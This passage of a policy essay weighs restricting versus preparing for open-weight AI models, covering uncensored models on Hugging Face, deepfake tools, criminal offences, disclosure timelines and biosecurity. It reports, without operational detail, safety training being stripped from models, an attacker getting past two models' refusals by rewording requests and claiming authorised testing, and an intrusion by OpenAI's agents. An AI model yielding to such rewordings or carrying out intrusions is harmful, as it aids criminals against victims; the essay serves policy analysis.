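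Hugging Face's rules forbid content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, which archived them in May 2026. They also forbid content that attempts to generate malicious code. Because the rules depend on a model's purpose, they may not cover a model that answers every question but wasn't designed for break-ins.

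In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 with a name that labeled it for offensive cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that the same user still had another uncensored GLM-5.3 on the site in November, without that label in its name. Another user's version was also still there, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed the first version and left the other two.

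If the site judges a model's purpose mainly by its label, an uploader can keep the model online by describing it more carefully. The second version is harder to excuse because its description appears to break the rules.

Critics worry most about how easy it is to get models with their safeguards already removed. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks offering such models to everyone is very different. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called abliterated models "certainly problematic".

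Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, regards safety training as censorship. He says removing it "turns a model into an answering machine" and that doing so does not show bad intent. Hugging Face has reason to sympathise. When it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, leading American models refused to help, so its staff used GLM-5.2 instead. Security work often looks like an attack, and a defender in an emergency cannot wait for a company to approve an exception. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn".

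The defenders have a good case for keeping most of these models, but a weaker one for treating them all alike. A small uncensored model for writing fiction poses little danger, while an uncensored GLM-5.3 gives unskilled attackers help they could not easily get elsewhere. Hugging Face could reserve its strictest checks for modified versions of the few most capable models and require users to verify their identity before downloading them. Honest security researchers would keep their access, and thousands of harmless models would be unaffected. The original weights would stay online, so the checks would deter only people who could not remove the refusals themselves.

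Nvidia has announced that it is buying Hugging Face. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, so it has a commercial reason to keep the site's collection large. But it also needs export licences from the US government, which gives officials a new way to press the site to remove models. It is too early to say which of these influences will matter more.

### Clear rules, weak enforcement

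Hugging Face's rules on sexual deepfakes are much clearer. They ban sexual content made without explicit consent, but Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* easily found dozens of models made to produce pornographic images of female celebrities. The company removed some after such reports. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that, as of June 2026, the site still hosted many others and most of the uploaders Transformer had identified still had their accounts.

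The problem extends to general image-editing models. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face complied with a plain request to undress a woman when a European watchdog tested them. Only 3% of the tools had any moderation.

When one site acts, users can move to another. Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, and users then put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Sites could slow this by sharing digital fingerprints of banned files and automatically blocking exact copies. Slightly altering a file changes its fingerprint, but many uploaders would not bother. Payment companies may have more influence than regulators over a site that needs their services,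 but they have none over free copies passed between individuals.

### Punishing the person who makes the tool

Criminal law can apply directly to small developers. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed an offence covering AI tools for producing child abuse imagery. As drafted, it applies to anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a program or electronic file made or adapted to create such images, and it carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A conviction would not require proof that the person had produced any images.

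The offence suits small-scale development. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making abuse imagery. Someone has to adapt a general model for that purpose, and the adapted version has no lawful use. The training pictures, file names and messages on a suspect's computer can help prove the model's purpose. A general image model stays legal because its maker did not design it to produce such imagery.

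Such a broad ban can also obstruct safety testing, because a researcher may be committing a crime by checking whether a model can produce abuse images. In November 2025, the British government therefore proposed letting authorised technology companies and child-protection groups run these tests.

The easiest extension of criminal law would be to cover tools for making sexual deepfakes of adults. Sharing such images without consent was illegal in Britain and the United States in December 2025, but neither country had explicitly banned distributing tools for making them, according to Transformer. A model that generates one woman's face could have an innocent use, such as an authorised film effect, so prosecutors would have to prove a sexual purpose and a lack of consent. On Hugging Face, explicit file names often made the sexual purpose obvious.

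### Would the same approach work for hacking or biology?

Britain already has a comparable offence for hacking tools. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is a crime to make, adapt or supply a program or data intending it to be used for hacking, or to supply one believing that such use is likely. The wording seems broad enough to cover a model's weights. Advertising a model as a tested source of ransomware would be strong evidence of that intention or belief.

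Proving intent is much harder when the uploader only calls the model "uncensored", because many users of security tools are honest. A careful uploader can choose neutral words, as on Hugging Face, but investigators can examine private messages, payments and training data that a hosting site doesn't have. The law therefore works best against people who sell to criminals, and poorly against someone who publishes a powerful model for everyone without asking how they will use it.

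Biology raises the same problem with higher stakes. American law makes it a crime to distribute information about making a weapon of mass destruction if the distributor intends the information to be used in a violent crime. A similar offence could cover someone who trains a biological model to help a terrorist group. But the virus data used to train such a model can also help scientists develop vaccines, and the finished model may not reveal why someone trained it.

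Legislators could avoid the question of intent by banning any modification that gives a model a dangerous ability. Such a law would also cover the people who test safeguards, including the teams that modified Evo 2, gpt-oss and GLM-5.3 to measure the danger. The law would need an exemption for this work, and a small academic team might find it harder than a large company to get official permission.

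A developer could also easily break such a law by accident. Even Z.ai misjudged what its training would do, and a hobbyist has far less capacity to test for such changes. A fairer offence would require proof that, before sharing the model, the developer knew about the dangerous ability or ignored an obvious risk of creating it.

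## Is it better to restrict access or to prepare for it?

Every control described so far leaves capable models within reach of some small developers. Governments could try harder to keep dangerous models out of circulation, or they could prepare for them to spread. For computer security, the case for preparation is stronger, although some defenders used their time in 2026 far better than others. In biology, defences take much longer to build, so delaying access is worth more.

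### The case for restriction

Wrongly withholding a harmless model is easier to correct than wrongly publishing a dangerous one, because a company can release a withheld model later but cannot recall a published one. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter supporting open weights signed by more than 200 companies and organisations, acknowledges that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

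There are enough terrorists that some will try to use AI for mass killing, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions of people. The policy researcher Helen Toner accepts all of this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, but rejects long-term restriction as the answer.

Even a temporary restriction can help. Anthropic gave some companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and two of them, Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, used it to find and repair flaws in their own software. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, suggests that a few weeks' head start may have been all such companies needed.

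Some advocates of restriction worry mainly about China. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says security officials are alarmed by Chinese models that write sophisticated code, cost little and lack safeguards. But banning the use of these models in the United States would not stop a criminal abroad from downloading one.

### The adaptation buffer

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner replies that this gets harder every year, because terrorists need only a model good enough for their attack, and such a model keeps getting cheaper to train. In her view, a government would have to monitor ever smaller projects and eventually home computers.

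Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until the traces in an ordinary plot of land are enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that real nuclear controls took inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that they were enforceable partly because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

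Toner would instead use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous ability appearing in frontier models and becoming widely available. During this period, defenders know what is coming and can prepare. A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying the ability's spread or by predicting it earlier. Toner therefore supports some restriction, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while, as long as defenders use the time.

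She doesn't promise that this will work. Several threats might arrive at once, or someone might find a way to make already public models much better at hacking. Z.ai did something close to the latter when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 without changing the base model.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on tightening security. He describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The man claimed to be doing authorised security tests, and in more than 1,000 sessions the models flagged only ten policy violations between them. He got round each one by rewording his request.

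This case is good evidence that refusals alone do not keep hacking skills from criminals, because a criminal and an honest tester can ask for the same thing. It is weaker evidence against checking customers' identities, which might have exposed the attacker. The case should also worry people who favour wide access, since the attacker seems to have had little skill of his own.

### What wide access protects

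Supporters of openness argue that restriction fails and also that wide access makes people safer. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng supports the safety argument with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where GLM-5.2 helped the investigation after a commercial model had refused. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to another company.

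One incident cannot show that open models help defenders more than attackers. A closed model with fewer restrictions for verified defenders could have done the same analysis. Anthropic runs such a programme, but a company under attack may not have time to apply and may not want to hand over its data.

Open weights also serve research. Lambert (2026), in *Lessons from the hacks*, argues that outsiders need them to study how large-scale reinforcement learning changes a model's behaviour. Otherwise, the public would depend on a few companies to explain the risks of their own products. Lambert also thinks a ban would make people less motivated to prepare, even though someone would build an equally capable model anyway. The events of 2026 partly contradict the claim about motivation, because one of the largest efforts to repair software began when Anthropic announced that it was withholding a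 model.

Supporters of open weights also want to stop a few companies from controlling a technology that everyone depends on. In June 2026, the US government banned worldwide access to Anthropic's Mythos, then lifted the ban at the end of the month. Aspen Digital notes that organisations now have to plan for losing access to frontier models at short notice. A business with downloaded weights can keep using them during such a ban. But open weights do much less to limit the power of the companies with the strongest models, because those companies stay months ahead and own most of the chips.

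Nearly everyone in this debate has a commercial interest in it. Nvidia and the cloud companies that signed the industry letter profit when customers run their own models, and Hugging Face, Arcee and Prime Intellect have built their businesses on open weights. Lambert's publication, Interconnects AI, also signed. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign, but OpenAI and Google did. According to Uren, a source close to the Trump administration told Axios that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Z.ai's product director has said that the company needs to be open for people to use its models. These interests are a good reason to check the arguments against what has happened, though they do not make any of the arguments wrong.

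### How much time did defenders have?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives defenders access to Mythos models. In late August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which built exploits almost as well as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test. Defenders therefore had a buffer of about 140 days before anyone could download a model with similar ability.

Anthropic's policy has been to give software maintainers up to 90 days to repair a flaw before it publishes the details. Users then have to install the repair. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of those that attackers have exploited rose from 32 to 43 days. If both steps took that long, a flaw reported on the first day would take:

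90 + 43 = 133 days

That leaves one week to spare, and half of users would still be exposed. Many maintainers work faster than this, but a fix for a flaw discovered in July was unlikely to reach most users in time.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the disclosure limit to 30 days for serious flaws reported from January 2027, and 45 days for others. The company says that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so the flaw may not stay secret for 90 days. The same sum then gives 73 days. But a shorter deadline does not give volunteers more time to work, and Anthropic accepts that critical infrastructure and some other systems will need longer.

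### Did they use it?

By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws recorded that year (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase in recorded flaws to AI-assisted searches. It found that attackers had exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, roughly the same share as before.

A steady percentage can sound reassuring, but the total has doubled. If the share was also 1.4% in 2025, attackers exploited about 670 of that year's flaws and about 1,400 of those recorded by mid-November 2026. Other counts give a mixed picture:

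| Count | 2025 | 2026, to November |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded flaws (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 (full year) | 97,664 |
| Additions to the US list of exploited flaws | 224 | 324 |
| Microsoft's own flaws | about 1,200 | 5,552 |
| Microsoft's flaws marked as exploited | 23 | 21 |

*CISA KEV 2026* (2026), by the small firm KBY Technologies, provides the figures for additions to the US list, and the same firm's *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) provides those for Microsoft. The 224 additions appear to cover only part of 2025. Microsoft published almost five times as many flaws as in 2025, but the number marked as exploited hardly changed. A successful defence would produce this pattern, with the company finding and repairing its flaws before anyone used them. By the firm's comparison, however, additions to the US list rose by 45%, and those for Cisco rose from 7 to 22, even though Cisco is a Glasswing partner.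 Early access to a strong model is not enough if customers are slow to install repairs.

None of these counts shows whether AI has helped attackers or defenders more. They include only attacks that somebody noticed, and they do not record whether the attacker used AI, let alone an open-weight model. The US list can also grow because attackers have turned to old flaws. The 1.4% depends heavily on how hard people search for flaws, since finding thousands of obscure ones would lower the percentage without making anyone safer.

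*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a critical review by VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 4,866 more that Anthropic had found and reported to maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%.

The repair rate based on 217 fixed flaws is probably too low. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 repaired flaws on its dashboard out of 5,087 reported by 2 November, or 12%. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 217 are only the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft find in their own products and repair privately.

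Some of the reports may also be wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without the independent check it arranged for the rest. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and had confirmed only six, all of low severity. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a reason to criticise a free source.

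As of May, maintainers had repaired 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to Anthropic figures quoted by Openwall (2026). The share repaired has since risen from 6% to 12%, but the number of unrepaired reports has also grown, from about 1,500 to 4,458, because Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day between late May and early November while maintainers repaired about three.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But most people who report a flaw try to get it fixed before attackers learn of it, so the small number of exploited flaws may equally mean that the reporting worked.

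### Does attack or defence gain more?

A software repair removes a flaw for everyone who installs it, at almost no cost per copy, and an attacker's discovery is useful only until then. This should favour defenders in the long run, especially if different models tend to find the same flaws, because a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it before an attacker uses it. VulnCheck's figures for the ledger suggest that such overlap is common, since findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November.

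The same overlap helps attackers until a flaw is patched. Aspen Digital reports that the average gap between a flaw becoming public and attackers using it is now under a day. A published patch can show attackers where to look, and they may need only hours to exploit the flaw, while a hospital or a water company needs weeks to install the patch. The advantage goes to whoever acts faster, and in 2026 that depended largely on money and staff. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, while several volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

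### Who pays?

Restriction mostly burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Researchers lose models to study, start-ups pay more, and small security teams lose tools that larger ones can still get through private agreements. Wide access burdens victims of attacks and the volunteers who maintain free software, though neither group chose to release the model.

Preparation could spread the burden more fairly, but only if somebody pays for the work. If each of the 4,458 reports still without a repair took one working day to check and resolve, the backlog would occupy about 20 people for a year. The true figure could be several times higher, and the work needs people who know each project well. Even so, the cost would be small compared with the budgets of the companies that build and sell these models. Aspen Digital wants the US government to give critical infrastructure operators AI tools and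 training in how to check the results, since a tool that produces thousands of unverified warnings may only add to their work.

### Biology gives defenders less time

A computer can install a software fix within minutes of its release, but protecting a population from a pathogen takes much longer. Scientists have to develop and test a vaccine, factories have to make enough of it, and health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time. The fastest Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first approvals, and much of the world waited longer for doses. Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider perfect resilience to pathogens nearly impossible. A buffer of four to eight months might be enough to repair important software, but it is too short to develop a vaccine and protect a population with it.

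Some defences can be ready before anyone knows which pathogen to expect. Governments can stockpile protective equipment and monitor for unusual outbreaks, and researchers can work on antiviral drugs that act against many viruses. Companies that make custom DNA for laboratories can also compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check the buyer when they find a match. This DNA-synthesis screening needs the co-operation of a limited number of companies, but an attacker has to find only one that doesn't screen. AI might also help to design a dangerous sequence that doesn't resemble anything on the list, so the companies would have to keep improving their software.

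Toner thought the buffer for one biological danger had already begun when OpenAI said its Deep Research tool, released in February 2025, was close to being able to help novices create known threats. Almost two years have passed since then. The screening rules she gives as an example were part of President Biden's order on AI, which has been revoked.

The case for restriction is therefore stronger in biology than in computer security. Restriction gives defenders time to prepare, which they need more of in biology, and it may also hinder their work less there. Almost everyone who protects a computer network needs to understand attacks, while far fewer scientists need a model that can help make a pathogen more dangerous. Those scientists include vaccine researchers, however, so a complete ban would do some harm to defence.

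### Policies the camps could share

People on all sides could support testing open-weight models before release. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI to develop evaluations based on the assumption that outsiders will remove a model's safeguards. The results would show advocates of restriction which models are dangerous and show defenders what to prepare for. The industry letter also asks for investment in evaluation. But the current American system of voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

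A short delay before release could also win wide support if selected defenders could use the model in the meantime. It would work best if the developer set the release date according to how many serious flaws were still unfixed. Supporters of openness would need assurance that the delay would end, such as a maximum length that only new evidence of danger could extend.

Funding for software maintainers and biological defences should be easier to agree on than access restrictions, because it doesn't require taking a model away from anyone. Disease monitoring and protective equipment would also help in a natural outbreak, so they would be worth having even if AI adds little to the threat. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) presents such measures as a complement to limiting what models can do.

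The camps would still disagree about a model that failed its tests. Those who favour restriction would want the power to stop its release. The industry letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but waiting for demonstrated harm may be too late in the case of a biological weapon. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that a government without agreed procedures is likely to overreact in a crisis, and they think this nearly happened with Mythos. Even good US procedures would not bind a Chinese developer, although Uren expects the Chinese government to become less comfortable with such releases as the models grow more dangerous.
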